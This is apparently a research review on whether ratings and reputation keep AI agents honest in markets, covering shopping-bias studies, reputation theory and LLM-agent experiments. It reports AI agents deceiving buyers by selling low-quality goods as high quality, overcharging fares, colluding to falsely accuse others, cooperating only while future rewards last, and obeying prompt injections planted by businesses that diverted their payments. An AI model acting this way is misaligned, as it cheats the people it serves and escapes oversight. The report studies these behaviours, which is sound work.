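attractiveness = 8.3 × stars + 0.74 × ln(reviews) − 1.61 × ln(price) + terms for position, labels and the product itself.

The chance that the agent chooses a product is e^(attractiveness) divided by the sum of e^(attractiveness) over all eight products. For GPT-4.1, a rating 0.1 stars higher adds 0.83 to a product's attractiveness, which multiplies its odds of being chosen by e^0.83, or about 2.3. A product that GPT-4.1 chose 10 percent of the time would then be chosen 20.3 percent of the time. The same increase in rating would raise a product's share from 10 percent to 15.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4 and to 16.0 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

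The effect also has a price. The next table shows how much more a seller could charge after each improvement without losing sales.

| Improvement | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 stars more | about a third | 67% | about a quarter |
| Twice as many reviews | 19% | 37% | 17% |
| "Overall Pick" label from the shop | 92% | 65% | 138% |
| Top row instead of bottom row | roughly double | roughly double | 17% |

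These estimates can be used to work out roughly how the models would choose among the four booking agents. This is a stretch, because Allouah and colleagues made modest changes to Amazon listings and tested nothing like a provider with two ratings. Suppose a good rating means five stars and a bad one means one star, so that A and B average 4.6 and C averages 5.0. In a choice between A and B, the formulas give B 78 percent of the jobs with Claude Sonnet 4, 82 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 90 percent with GPT-4.1, so the models do favor a longer record. But the choice between B and C is close to even, with C getting 51, 46 and 48 percent respectively. Two perfect ratings would count for about as much as 200 ratings of which a tenth were bad, whereas the Beta rule with its even start puts B well ahead. The formula can't be applied to D, which has no ratings, because zero has no logarithm.

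Agents also overlook small advantages. In another test, the listings were identical except that one was rated 0.1 stars higher. Claude Sonnet 4 chose a different listing 29 percent of the time, GPT-4.1 about 15 percent, and the older GPT-4o 72 percent. Gemini 2.0 Flash made no errors. Larger rating differences led to fewer errors, unlike the near-binary pattern in ABxLab. This may be because ABxLab's two products are easier to compare than the eight in this test.

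Position on the page could outweigh all of this. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the same product about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row as when it was in the bottom right corner. The other models favoured different columns. Telling the models to ignore position barely helped. The bias also persisted when Allouah and colleagues replaced the page with a plain data list, which is closer to what an agent would receive from a registry. A registry that sorts providers by score would therefore help the top-rated provider through both its score and its place in the list.

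Such position preferences can change abruptly when a model is updated. After Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favoring the bottom row to favoring the top.

### Sellers and their claims

Choosing among several sellers of the same product is closer to choosing a provider, since only the price and the service differ. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave language models real Amazon offers of this kind, with each seller's rating, feedback, price and delivery time. By default, GPT-4.1 Nano tended to pick highly rated sellers. Mistral-Nemo also favored ratings and positive feedback, while Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B gave more weight to price. When told to focus on price, GPT-4.1 Nano took the cheapest offer in 70 percent of cases, up from 48 percent.

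These models are small. The researchers also did not alter the ratings, so the results show what the agents chose but not how much a higher score affected the choice. GPT-4.1 Nano is also the model that ignored ratings almost completely in ABxLab, so its behaviour evidently depends on how the options are presented to it.

Models can learn in training to favour familiar names, a tendency Khan and colleagues call a latent source preference. They measured these preferences in twelve models by attaching different names to equivalent content and counting which version each model chose. The preferences depended on context. When the names of shops were attached to products, the electronics chain Best Buy won 97 percent of its comparisons for electronics but only 51 percent for groceries. The form of the name also mattered. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80 percent of the time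 under its ordinary name and 53 percent under its social-media handle. In a test with news articles, telling the models not to favour any source had little effect. A booking agent that uses the name of a famous travel company, with or without permission, may therefore have an initial advantage over a better-rated one identified only by a number.

A provider can also praise itself. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured what such praise is worth in money. They showed a model two products with the same price, star rating, number of ratings and specifications, and added one sentence to one of them. Then they raised that product's price step by step until the model chose it only half the time. The premium at that point is the sentence's price-equivalent. They ran 113,472 trials on seven models, using headphones and coffee machines as the products.

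When GPT-4o chose headphones, a recommendation by "audio experts" offset a price premium of 19.8 percent. A claim to be the best-selling model, with over 10,000 customers, offset 12.9 percent. "Chosen by over 1,000 customers" offset only 1.3 percent, and a warning that few were left in stock offset 1.6 percent. The best-seller claim offset 13.4 percent for Llama-3.3-70B but 1.8 percent for Claude Sonnet, partly because models differ in how sharply they react to price.

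Raising the price in steps revealed differences that don't show up in counts of choices. At equal prices, GPT-4o almost always picked the product with the best-seller claim, but it also almost always picked a product with a neutral factual sentence. The neutral sentence stopped having this effect once the product cost 2 percent more. The large percentages from ABxLab need the same caution, because they measure how often an agent prefers the better-rated product when prices are similar, not how much more it would pay. The audit by Buecheler and colleagues can't show how much more either, because it did not vary the level of the star rating. It did express the same rating on a different scale, which did not affect GPT-4o's choices.

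The seller in these tests did not have to prove what its sentence claimed. Agents that choose software tools from public registries don't seem to require proof either. According to *Advertising to Agents* (2026), they gave checkable claims no more weight than empty praise, and a warning in their instructions helped only one model in five. The paper recommends that registries list capabilities in fixed fields and keep sales text out of the agent's sight. Ratings from other clients would at least be harder for a provider to write itself, if the registry can tell clients from the provider's friends.

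### A market with agents on both sides

In all these experiments, the agent only reads a page or a list. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market in which agents deal with other agents. An assistant agent represents each customer, and a service agent represents each business. The assistant searches a directory, writes to businesses, receives offers and pays for one. The businesses are invented Mexican restaurants and building contractors, and a market has up to 100 customers and 300 businesses.

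Each customer wants one to three items and one or two extras, such as live music with the meal. Assistants learn the prices and extras by asking. A purchase is worth twice the items' usual price to the customer if it meets every requirement, and nothing otherwise. The customer's gain is this value minus the price paid, which lets the researchers compare each market with the best possible result. They repeated every experiment five times.

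When the directory returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to that best result. The assistants did worse with an ordinary text search, and worse still with longer lists of results. Going from three results to a hundred reduced customers' total gain by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models wrote to only a few businesses, however many they could see.

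To test for order effects, Bansal and colleagues first listed three identical businesses in different positions. The leading models chose almost evenly among them, but the small Qwen3-4B chose the third one 57 percent of the time for restaurants and 67 percent for contractors. These effects were milder than the position effects in ACES, where agents read the full selection on one page and chose at once.

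The order in which offers arrived had a far stronger effect. Assistants accepted the first offer 60 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the model and the market, and almost never accepted the third. In some conditions GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always took the first. Even GPT-4.1, the most open to alternatives, accepted first offers from contractors 60 percent of the time and third offers 13 percent of the time. Taking the first acceptable offer does little harm if all offers are alike, but when they differ, a business gains more by answering quickly than by offering better food or a lower price.

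A travel agent with this habit would hire whichever booking agent replied first, so ratings could not affect that choice. They could affect the earlier decision about which agents to contact. A client that wants to use ratings should therefore filter by them before it asks for offers, or have its software hold back all offers until a deadline.

Bansal and colleagues also let businesses lie in their descriptions. Some claimed awards they had not won, invented reviews and satisfied customers, or warned of food poisoning at competitors. Others used prompt injection, which is text written to look like an instruction to the model, such as an order to choose this restaurant regardless of other factors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these tactics. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them too, although Gemini was somewhat vulnerable to the more aggressive injections. GPT-4o and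 two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were highly vulnerable, and injections often diverted all their payments to the dishonest business. False claims of awards and popularity also won business from the two small models.

This resistance seems to contradict ABxLab, where a line of sales text shifted Claude Sonnet 4's choices by as much as 56 points, but the two studies used different model versions and tasks. Assistants in the marketplace had a specific order to fill and could compare menus and prices, while the sales text in ABxLab had the most effect when products were otherwise equal. Sales claims may have less influence on an agent with a precise request.

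The marketplace had no rating system, though Bansal and colleagues mention reviews and ratings as features that others could add. They also kept the market static, so no agent learned from an earlier purchase.

### Agents that choose other agents

The evidence so far concerns shops and sellers, and no published experiment appears to have varied the public ratings of AI agents for hire and recorded which of them other agents chose. Krishanamachari and Rajesh simulated such a market for AgentRank-UC, but the clients in it followed a formula. *Toolflation* (2026), an experiment on a market for software tools, deliberately leaves out reputation by hiding vendors' names and usage counts, so that buyers judge each tool by its description.

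The closest to a direct test is *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026). Four clients and four experts, all running on GPT-5.1, traded for 16 rounds. Each client had a large or a small problem but didn't know which. The expert knew, and could sell a cheap treatment that fixed only small problems or charge for an expensive one without carrying it out. In half of the conditions, clients could recognise an expert from earlier rounds and avoid it after a bad result. The other conditions hid the experts' identities.

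The ability to recognise experts made little difference and had no consistent effect on the total gains from trade. Clients looked mainly at the price and entered the market when it was low enough, without working out which prices gave an expert a reason to cheat. Business was more concentrated on a few experts than in an earlier experiment with people. But each client knew only its own history, so the experiment tested private memory. A client that sees ratings from two hundred others has far more information than one that has met an expert twice.

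Other work shows that clients respond to what an agent displays about itself. In *Not Birds of a Feather* (2026), a few sentences about candidates' personalities moved their share of selections anywhere from 0 to 100 percent, although their stated abilities were the same. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. Swapping the labels for agents' model families nearly tripled how often a coordinating agent obtained advice from an agent with a harmful goal. Since these newer models react to such labels, they probably also react to a score out of 100, but nobody has measured how strongly. GPT-5, from 2025, is among the newest models whose response to ratings is known.

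Agents for hire also differ from toothpaste in ways that could make ratings matter more or less. Language models learned from decades of shoppers' writing about star ratings but from little text about registries of agents, where a score of 80 with no label may stand for quality or for response time, so ratings might sway them less. But there are few other clues about a stranger's agent, so its score might count for more, much as price did for most models in ABxLab once ratings were equal.

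### The reward for a small lead

If clients treat agents for hire as the ACES models treated products, small differences in score will shift a lot of work between agents. On the estimates by Allouah and colleagues, a booking agent that wins 100 of 1,000 bookings a month and earns €10 on each would gain 54 to 103 more bookings a month from another tenth of a star, worth €540 to €1,030. When many clients run the same model, a small lead tends to sway them all in the same direction, whereas it sways only some people, whose choices vary more.

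A provider can gain that tenth of a star through better work or false ratings. If the registry shows a plain average, A, which has only ten real ratings, needs four false five-star ratings, while B, which has 200, needs 67. Whether the fraud is profitable depends on how much each false rating costs.

Attacking a rival can be even more effective. One false one-star rating would pull A's average down from 4.6 to about 4.3. If A had been winning a tenth of the jobs, its share would fall to 1 or 2 percent under the fitted formulas. That drop is well outside the range of the experiments, so the exact figure is unreliable. An honest failure would lower A's average just as much as the false rating.

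## When does the risk of losing a good rating keep an agent honest?

If a tenth of a star brings in hundreds of euros a month, a provider has good reason to protect its rating, but it also has reason to cheat whenever it could gain more by cheating on one job than the rating is worth. Theorists compared these two gains long before AI agents existed, first for people who help strangers and later for traders on the internet. Their models show when honesty is the better choice, but the results come from mathematics and simulation, not from observing agents at work.

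### Helping strangers

Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, asked why anyone would help a stranger who will never return the favour. In their model, players meet in random pairs, and one can help the other. The helper loses c, and the other player gains a larger amount, b. A player's image score goes up by one when it helps and down by one when it refuses. If enough players help only those with good scores, third parties later reward the helper, which biologists call indirect reciprocity.

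A simplified version has only two scores, good and bad, and each player's score depends on what it did the last time somebody needed its help. A player knows any given partner's score with probability q, and treats partners it knows nothing about as good. Suppose everyone else follows this rule and one player always refuses to help. It saves c each time somebody asks. Once its score is bad, it also loses b whenever it needs help from somebody who knows its record, which is an average loss of q × b. Players give and need help equally often, so refusing stops paying in the long run if q × b is greater than c, or

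q > c/b.

With c = 1 and b = 3, more than a third of potential helpers must know the record.

The agents must also play enough rounds, because a cheat keeps a good score until its first refusal. Nowak and Sigmund show that the average number of rounds must exceed (bq + c)/(bq − c). In the same example, the average must exceed two rounds if everybody knows every score, five if q is one half, and eleven if q is 0.4. Enough of the other players must also act on the scores. When q is one half, their formula requires at least two thirds of the population to do so, however many rounds there are.

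In a market for AI agents, q would be the chance that accurate news of a bad job reaches the next client. Suppose clients notice 60 percent of inflated fares and leave a bad rating for half of those, and 80 percent of later clients read the ratings. Then q is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.24, which is too low in the example above. A public registry can raise the share of clients who read ratings, but not the share of inflated fares that clients notice.

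Without a public record, reputation works worse in larger groups. In one set of simulations, about ten onlookers saw each interaction and nobody else learned of it. Cooperative strategies averaged 90 percent of the population in groups of 20, 47 percent in groups of 50 and 18 percent in groups of 100.

Even when everybody knew every score, cooperation rose and fell. Players who checked scores drove out the cheats. With no cheats left, players who helped everyone did just as well as those who checked, so the players who helped everyone could become more common by chance until cheats returned to exploit them. The same cycle might occur with AI agents if clients stop reading ratings because every provider they meet seems honest.

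Another weakness of image scoring is that a player who punishes a cheat by refusing to help it lowers its own score. Theorists have long argued about whether cooperation can survive this. Brandt and Sigmund (2005), in *Indirect reciprocity, image scoring, and moral hazard*, found that it can if each player's social network changes over time.

### Losing the next job

A travel agent pays booking agents rather than exchanging favours with them, and it punishes a bad one by hiring another, which biologists call partner choice. Switching doesn't hurt the travel agent's own record, and the agent loses almost nothing if an equally good provider is available. Clients therefore have little reason to stay with a provider that has cheated somebody else.

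The condition for honesty changes only slightly. A provider that cheats gains something now, but with probability q it loses the profit on jobs it would otherwise have won. Cheating is unprofitable if q times that lost profit is greater than the gain. If AI clients react to small differences in score as strongly as they did in the shopping experiments, a provider could lose most of its work because of a bad rating.

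However, work is only worth protecting if it is profitable. If competitors have forced a booking agent to lower its price to its costs, it loses revenue when clients leave, but no profit. Clients otherwise welcome fierce price competition, but it can weaken a provider's incentive to protect its rating. A provider with no serious competitors also has little to fear from a bad rating, because its clients have nowhere else to go.

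### Starting again under a new name

All of this assumes that a provider can't discard its record. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied what happens when participants can get a new name for free. They were thinking of people, such as traders on auction sites and members of online support groups.

In their model, players meet in random pairs each period. Two players who cooperate get 1 point each. A player who cheats a cooperating partner gets 2 points and the partner loses 1, while two players who both cheat get nothing. After each period, some players leave and others take their place. Players can look up what each name has done but can't see who is behind the name.

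If names are permanent, players can cooperate with newcomers and with veterans who followed the rules in the previous period, and cheat veterans who broke them. Full cooperation is then stable as long as players stay for at least two periods on average. If new names are free, this arrangement fails because a player can cheat for 2 points, take a new name, and cheat again in the next period as a newcomer whom everybody trusts.

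In theory, a rule that all players stop cooperating forever after a single offence would restore cooperation, because nobody would want to commit the first offence. But one malicious player, or one who pressed the wrong key, would then bring down the whole market. A market of AI agents could not survive under this rule, because some agents will always make mistakes.

Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population where mistakes sometimes happen, no stable arrangement achieves much more cooperation than making newcomers "pay their dues", which means putting up with poor treatment from veterans until they have a record. Suppose veterans cheat newcomers, who cooperate anyway. A veteran who cheats another veteran gains 1 extra point, but if it then takes a new name, it loses 1 point in the next period instead of gaining 1, so it gives up 2 points to gain 1.

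The social cost in the paper's title is that honest newcomers have to start at the same disadvantage as returning cheats, because nobody can tell them apart.

The dues of an AI agent might consist of a period without work. Suppose that an established booking agent earns 10 per period, that a newcomer earns nothing for its first five periods, and that the discount factor is 0.9, so income one period later is worth 90 percent as much. Counting from the first period after the reset, an agent that cheats and changes its name loses

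10 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656) ≈ 41,

plus the cost of the new identity. A theft worth 30 does not pay, but a theft worth 60 does.

| Periods without income after a reset | Loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 5 | 41 |
| 10 | 65 |
| 20 | 88 |
| Forever | 100 |

If the agent can rebuild its record in one period, it loses only 10 for cheating. Even if it were permanently excluded, it would lose no more than 100, so ratings alone cannot deter a theft of more than 100, however slowly newcomers gain trust. Longer waits also increase the losses of honest newcomers such as D, which would lose 41 with a wait of five periods, the same as a returning cheat.

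AI agents may be able to rebuild a record faster than people can. *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed in the Coming Labor Markets* (2025) points out that an agent can do many jobs at once because its owner can run many copies, limited mainly by the cost of computing. More jobs bring more reviews. Stone's SwarmScore gives an agent the full volume factor for fifty recent jobs, and an agent with many copies might finish fifty small jobs in an afternoon if it could find the clients. It would then rebuild its record much sooner under a scoring rule that counts jobs than under one that counts months.

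Friedman and Resnick also consider an entry fee. A fee of 41 would deter the same thefts as the five-period wait, but clients could trust newcomers at once, and the money would go to somebody instead of being wasted. However, the fee would keep out honest agents that expect to earn less than 41, such as one built for a single festival.

Their other proposal is a certificate that gives each person one pseudonym per market, without revealing who the person is. Members could then stay anonymous but could not escape a bad record by changing pseudonyms. For AI agents, the certificate would have to belong to the principal, since anyone can make another copy of the software.

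A principal about to close its business has no future income to lose, so it may cheat on its last jobs. Friedman and Resnick mention a model by the economist Steven Tadelis in which owners can secretly sell their names when they leave, which gives them a reason to keep the name's record clean to the end. Owners of ERC-8004 identities can sell them too.

### When a better reputation makes theft more tempting

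The calculation above treats the size of the theft as fixed, but clients entrust more money to providers with better records. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this effect and applies the model mainly to agents that use ERC-8004, ERC-8183 and x402.

They describe a provider's record with two numbers between 0 and 1. The reputation level, F, measures how good its ratings are, and the maturity, M, measures how much recent evidence supports them. A and B have the same level, because 90 percent of each provider's ratings are good, but B's record is more mature. The two numbers determine the provider's volume, which is the amount of business clients give it each period. In the numerical examples, volume as a share of the maximum is √(F × M). If the maximum is €1,000 per period, a provider with F = 0.9 and M = 0.1 handles €300, and one with F = 0.9 and M = 0.9 handles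 €900.

In each period, the provider chooses between honest work and a single large theft. If it works honestly, it earns a fee on its volume and decides how much effort to put into the service. More effort costs more but improves its future ratings. If it steals, it takes a large share of the volume, pays a fixed cost to get back into business, and starts again with a poor record. The provider picks the option with the higher discounted lifetime income, knowing that it will face the same choice in later periods.

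In the baseline, the fee is 6 percent and a thief can keep 70 percent of the volume. On the scale used here, getting back into business costs €50, and a new identity starts with a volume of €10. The results are easiest to calculate in the limiting case where records hardly change between periods. In that case, effort brings no reward and a thief never recovers its old volume. The table gives the outcomes for two providers when the discount factor is 0.9.

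| Provider | Volume per period | Value of honest work | Value of one theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short record, like A | €300 | €180 | €165 |
| Long record, like B | €900 | €540 | €585 |

The provider with the short record does better by staying honest, while the one with the long record does better by stealing. Stealing becomes the better choice above a volume of about €446. Each extra euro of volume adds 70 cents to the gain from stealing, but only 6 cents per period to the gain from honesty, or 60 cents in total after discounting. The fixed €50 therefore deters a provider only when it has little to steal.

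In general, writing θ for the share that a thief can keep, f for the fee and β for the discount factor, temptation grows with reputation in this limiting case if

θ > f/(1 − β).

If the provider is more patient, with a discount factor of 0.95, the extra euro is worth €1.20 to it in honest income, so a better reputation makes it less inclined to steal. If competition cuts the fee to 2 percent, the extra euro is worth only 20 cents at the original discount factor, and theft becomes attractive at a much lower volume.

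A client that sees B's 200 ratings may reasonably conclude that B can do the job, but it should not assume that B is the safest agent to hold the money for an expensive trip. Holding the payment in escrow or capping the provider's payment authorisation reduces the share that the provider can steal. The baseline share of 70 percent suits a provider that handles its clients' money, but one that sells data for 32 cents a request can steal very little from each client.

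These figures also suggest a problem with using the sale of identities to keep departing owners honest. An honest buyer would pay up to €540 for B's record, but a buyer who plans to steal €630 and never return would pay up to €630. B's owner would have a strong reason to keep its ratings clean until the sale, but would then sell to the thief.

A thief can also keep its old name and accept the bad ratings. Gatta and colleagues show that theft becomes more attractive if part of the thief's record survives. Under some aggregation rules, nearly all of it does. If B robbed one client and got one more bad rating, its score under the Beta rule would fall only from 0.896 to 0.892. Weighting ratings by transaction value, as Jøsang and Ismail suggest, would make the score fall further.

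Gatta and colleagues also solved the model by computer for cases where records change over time. They measured the share of combinations of level and maturity at which stealing was a provider's best choice. This share was generally smaller when a thief had to start again from nothing than when it could continue under its old name. Starting again therefore helps a provider whose record is already ruined but severely penalizes one with a good record, as long as thieves cannot avoid it.

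The model's parameters are illustrative, and nobody has yet estimated them from a real market of AI agents. The model also leaves out chance variation in ratings and dishonest reviewers. In the model, every theft damages the thief's record, so a provider that can steal without clients noticing would be more tempted than the model suggests.

### What a deposit adds

In the same model, a market can demand a stake from each provider in proportion to its volume. Suppose the stake is 10 percent and the provider could earn 3 percent per period on the money elsewhere. The provider with €900 of volume must deposit €90, which costs it €2.70 per period in lost returns. Honest work is now worth €513 to the provider and a theft is worth €495, so it stays honest.

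In this example, a stake of about 8 percent is enough to make honesty the better choice at every volume. If the provider cared only about the current period, the stake would have to be about 61 percent. Reputation can therefore greatly reduce the stake needed to keep a provider honest, even where reputation isn't enough by itself.

But a larger deposit can also make a high-volume provider more tempted to steal. A thief loses the deposit once, while an honest provider gives up the return on that money in every period. If the return is 3 percent per period and the discount factor is 0.9, each euro of deposit costs an honest provider 30 cents in the long run and a thief the full euro. If the provider could earn more than 10 percent per period elsewhere, each euro would cost it more if it stayed honest than if it stole.

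Gatta and colleagues prove that, in the limiting case, the cost of tying up a deposit never leads an otherwise honest provider to steal. The proof assumes that the return a provider could earn elsewhere is lower than its fee rate, so this cost is always less than the fee. They leave larger deposits to future work, but suggest that very large ones could backfire by making honest work unprofitable. A market could reduce the cost by paying interest on deposits or accepting assets that have few other uses.

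Stakes also affect the quality of honest work. In a separate analysis of providers that never steal, Gatta and colleagues found that raising the stake lowers a provider's best level of effort or leaves it unchanged. Better ratings bring in more business, but more business requires a larger deposit, which reduces the profit from the extra work.

Providers also tend to try less hard as their reputation rises, because each further improvement brings in less new business. They tend to try harder as their record grows longer, because a good score attracts more clients when a long record supports it. A provider with a long but mediocre record therefore has the most reason to try harder, and one with a few excellent ratings has the least.

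Gatta and colleagues recommend the smallest stake that prevents theft. A high stake also has a practical drawback, which is that it makes good ratings less valuable to the provider. Markets have to rely on ratings to discourage mediocre work because they can seldom confiscate a deposit for it.

### Who weighs the loss?

These models assume that somebody compares the gain from cheating with the loss of future income. Gatta and colleagues treat the agent and whoever controls it as a single decision-maker that seeks the highest possible income. *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning* also gives the agent an objective to maximise over many periods. But a real booking agent involves a principal who keeps the income, a prompt that contains the agent's instructions, and a language model that usually comes from another company. Any of these can change without the others.

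The theory fits best when the principal, rather than the language model, plans the theft. The principal can work out what the record is worth, wait until the agent handles more money than that, then take the money and register a new identity. A model trained to refuse to defraud clients may keep the agent honest at volumes where the theory predicts theft, but this protection is weak because the principal can install a different model or take the money directly from the agent's wallet.

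The risk of losing a good rating works poorly as a deterrent when the principal wants honest work but the software does something else. Suppose a principal tells its booking agent to earn as much as possible on each trip, and the agent starts to overstate fares. The principal may stand to lose 41 in future income, but the prompt doesn't mention this. The agent keeps overcharging until the principal notices the falling score and corrects the prompt, even though overcharging costs the principal more than it brings in.

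The company that supplies the language model has even less reason to care about B's rating. One update to the model could change the behaviour of thousands of booking agents at once, but the supplier would lose income only if enough of their principals switched to a competitor.

The discount factor also depends on the agent's principal. A principal with a hundred anonymous agents may be happy to sacrifice one of them for a quick profit. A well-known travel company has more to lose, because a scandal involving one agent could also drive customers away from its other services. Two agents with identical records can therefore have principals with very different amounts to lose, and the score alone doesn't show this.

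A principal could bring the agent's behaviour closer to its own interests by using the prompt to explain the consequences of a bad rating. The theory assumes that a language model would then turn down a profitable fraud, but experiments are needed to test this.

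## Do AI agents behave better when they are rated?

Researchers have begun to run such experiments by putting language models into games and simulated shops and varying what the agents can learn about each other's past conduct or the penalty for a bad record. In most cases the agents cooperated more or lied less when their conduct had consequences. It is harder to establish why. The agents may be weighing their future income, as the theory assumes, or following a cue in the researchers' prompt that a real booking agent's prompt would lack.

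### Cooperation with and without a record

In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) had 20 GPT-4o Mini agents play three games in pairs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators get 3 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and an agent that defects against a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. In an energy game, agents decide whether to join a programme that saves electricity for the community but inconveniences its members. In an investment game, one agent gives another money, which doubles, and the recipient either divides it as promised or keeps more.

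RepuNet runs entirely on prompts. After each encounter, an agent writes a short judgement of its partner, scores the partner from −1 to 1, and decides whether to deal with it again. It also writes a judgement of its own standing. If the encounter pleased or annoyed the agent, it can gossip to a third agent, which considers how credible the gossip is before revising its opinion. RepuNet has no shared registry, so an agent can have a different reputation with each agent it has met.

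Ren and colleagues ran each game five times, with and without the parts of the system. The table gives the cooperation rate over the last five rounds.

| Condition | Prisoner's Dilemma | Energy programme | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Most of the improvement in RepuNet came from the agents' own written judgements. Adding gossip raised cooperation by only two to four points, so the experiment is better evidence on private memory and the freedom to drop a partner than on shared ratings. Private memory had little effect in Erlei and Meub's market for expert services, but the clients there did not know which treatment they needed, whereas RepuNet's agents could see what their partner had done.

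In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the prompts described ten agents as altruistic and ten as self-interested. If all of them played equally often, the altruists cooperated at most 18 percent of the time without RepuNet, and the self-interested agents cooperated at least 86 percent of the time with it. RepuNet therefore did more than help the altruists find each other. Still, cooperation starts more easily when half the agents are altruists, and a market of booking agents may not have that advantage.

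Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, told every agent in its prompt that it was self-interested, far-sighted and rational. The main game is Nowak and Sigmund's helping game, in which a donor decides whether to help a recipient it will never meet again. When gossip is switched on, the recipient posts a message about the donor that all agents can read. Otherwise, only the recipient learns what the donor did.

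The researchers ran each of eight models five times. They classify four as chat models and four as reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The table shows the share of decisions in which donors helped.

| Model | Class | Gossip off | Gossip on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | chat | 36% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | chat | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | chat | 0% | 94% |
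| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | chat | 8% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | reasoning | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2 | reasoning | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | reasoning | 0% | 69% |

Gossip increased cooperation in every model. With gossip, cooperation averaged 87 percent for the chat models and 85 percent for the reasoning models. Results varied widely between runs for the three models that cooperated least. In some of those runs, the agents probably ended up generally refusing to donate. In theory, that outcome is also stable, because messages deter nobody if donors ignore them.

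Reasoning and chat models differed more when helping was not in the donor's interest. Without gossip, the reasoning models never helped, while two chat models sometimes did. In another version, the prompt announced when the game would end. A selfish donor should refuse in the last round because nobody can reward it afterward. That removes the reason to help in the round before, and so on back to the start. The reasoning models mostly refused there even with gossip, while some chat models kept helping. Reasoning models also helped less when the prompt gave future rewards a lower weight.

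This is the best evidence so far that some agents respond to the incentive and not just to being watched. It also suggests that reputation will restrain a reasoning model only while the model expects the game to continue. If a principal tells its booking agent that the service will shut down on Friday, the agent might become less reliable before then.

### What agents tell each other

Ren and colleagues found that about 90 percent of the gossip in their energy game was positive. They conclude that language-model agents, unlike people, prefer to share good news. However, 85 percent of the agents were joining the programme by the end, so most of the available news was good, and agents with no preference would also have produced mostly praise. To show a bias, the researchers would have to compare how often agents gossip after good conduct and after bad conduct.

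Zhu and colleagues came closer to this comparison. In their study, recipients had to post a message every time and chose one of five tones: praise, neutral comment, mockery, complaint or harsh criticism. Most models praised donors who helped. When a donor refused, the reasoning models mostly criticised it, while the chat models mostly posted neutral comments. Readers of a neutral comment still learn that the donor refused, but a client that is equally mild about a lost hotel reservation may also give the booking agent a middling score.

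Cooperation also depended on the form of the message. It dropped sharply when the researchers replaced the messages with a bare 1 or 0 and did not explain which was good. Explaining the code helped, but several models still cooperated less than they had with full messages. Feedback in the ERC-8004 registry can also leave a value unexplained, because the explanatory labels are optional.

In another test, two agents refused every request, praised each other and falsely accused the rest. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more on average than the pair, because they compared the public messages with their own experience and stopped helping the pair. A client that has never dealt with any of the agents can't make that comparison.

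### Passing off low quality as high

Unlike a donor, a booking agent that sells its services may be tempted to describe its work as better than it is. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) simulated a shop in which ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. They ran each condition five times.

The platform fixes the prices. A high-quality unit costs $4 to make, sells for $8 and is worth $12 to the buyer. A low-quality unit costs $2, sells for $3 and is worth $4. A seller that advertises a low-quality unit as high quality earns $6 instead of the $4 from a genuine one, and the buyer loses $4. Buyers discover the true quality after the purchase and give the seller a thumbs up or a thumbs down, which the platform displays after a delay.

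In the comparison condition, sellers can also back a claim with a deposit, which the researchers call a truth warrant. It works as follows:

1. The seller stakes $8 on its claim that a unit is of high quality.
2. A buyer who receives a low-quality unit can pay $1 to challenge the claim.
3. If the claim was false, the buyer receives the $8, and the seller ends up losing $2 on the sale.

On goods with a deposit, honesty pays better than lying as soon as buyers challenge more than a quarter of the lies.

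| Average per run | Ratings only | Ratings and optional deposit |
|---|---|---|
| Units sold | 357 | 462 |
| Low-quality units sold as high quality | 46 | 14 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

Fraudulent sales fell from 13 percent of the total to 3 percent, and both sides earned more. These figures are rough because the number of frauds in the ratings-only market varied a lot between runs. In results accompanying interviews with the sellers, Lei and colleagues report a much higher figure for this market, with 26 percent of listed units fraudulent.

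The experiment can't show whether ratings deter fraud, because bad ratings didn't reduce a seller's sales. The buyers had so much money that they bought every unit on offer, whatever the seller's record. A seller could spend its budget of $18 per round on nine low-quality units, advertise them all as high quality and earn $54, while an honest seller of high-quality units earned $16. If all ten sellers had lied in every round, they would have made $5,400 in total, more than four times what they did make.

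The sellers were therefore much more honest than sellers trying to maximise their income would have been. They may have believed their prompt, which told them that a higher rating might attract more buyers and that buyers might not be able to afford everything. GPT-4o may also be reluctant to defraud customers even without ratings. A condition without ratings would help separate these explanations, but Lei and colleagues did not include one.

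The deposit's effect is just as hard to explain by income alone. The deposit was optional and everything sold anyway, so a seller willing to cheat to maximize its income would have skipped the deposit and kept its $6.

### A penalty based on complaints

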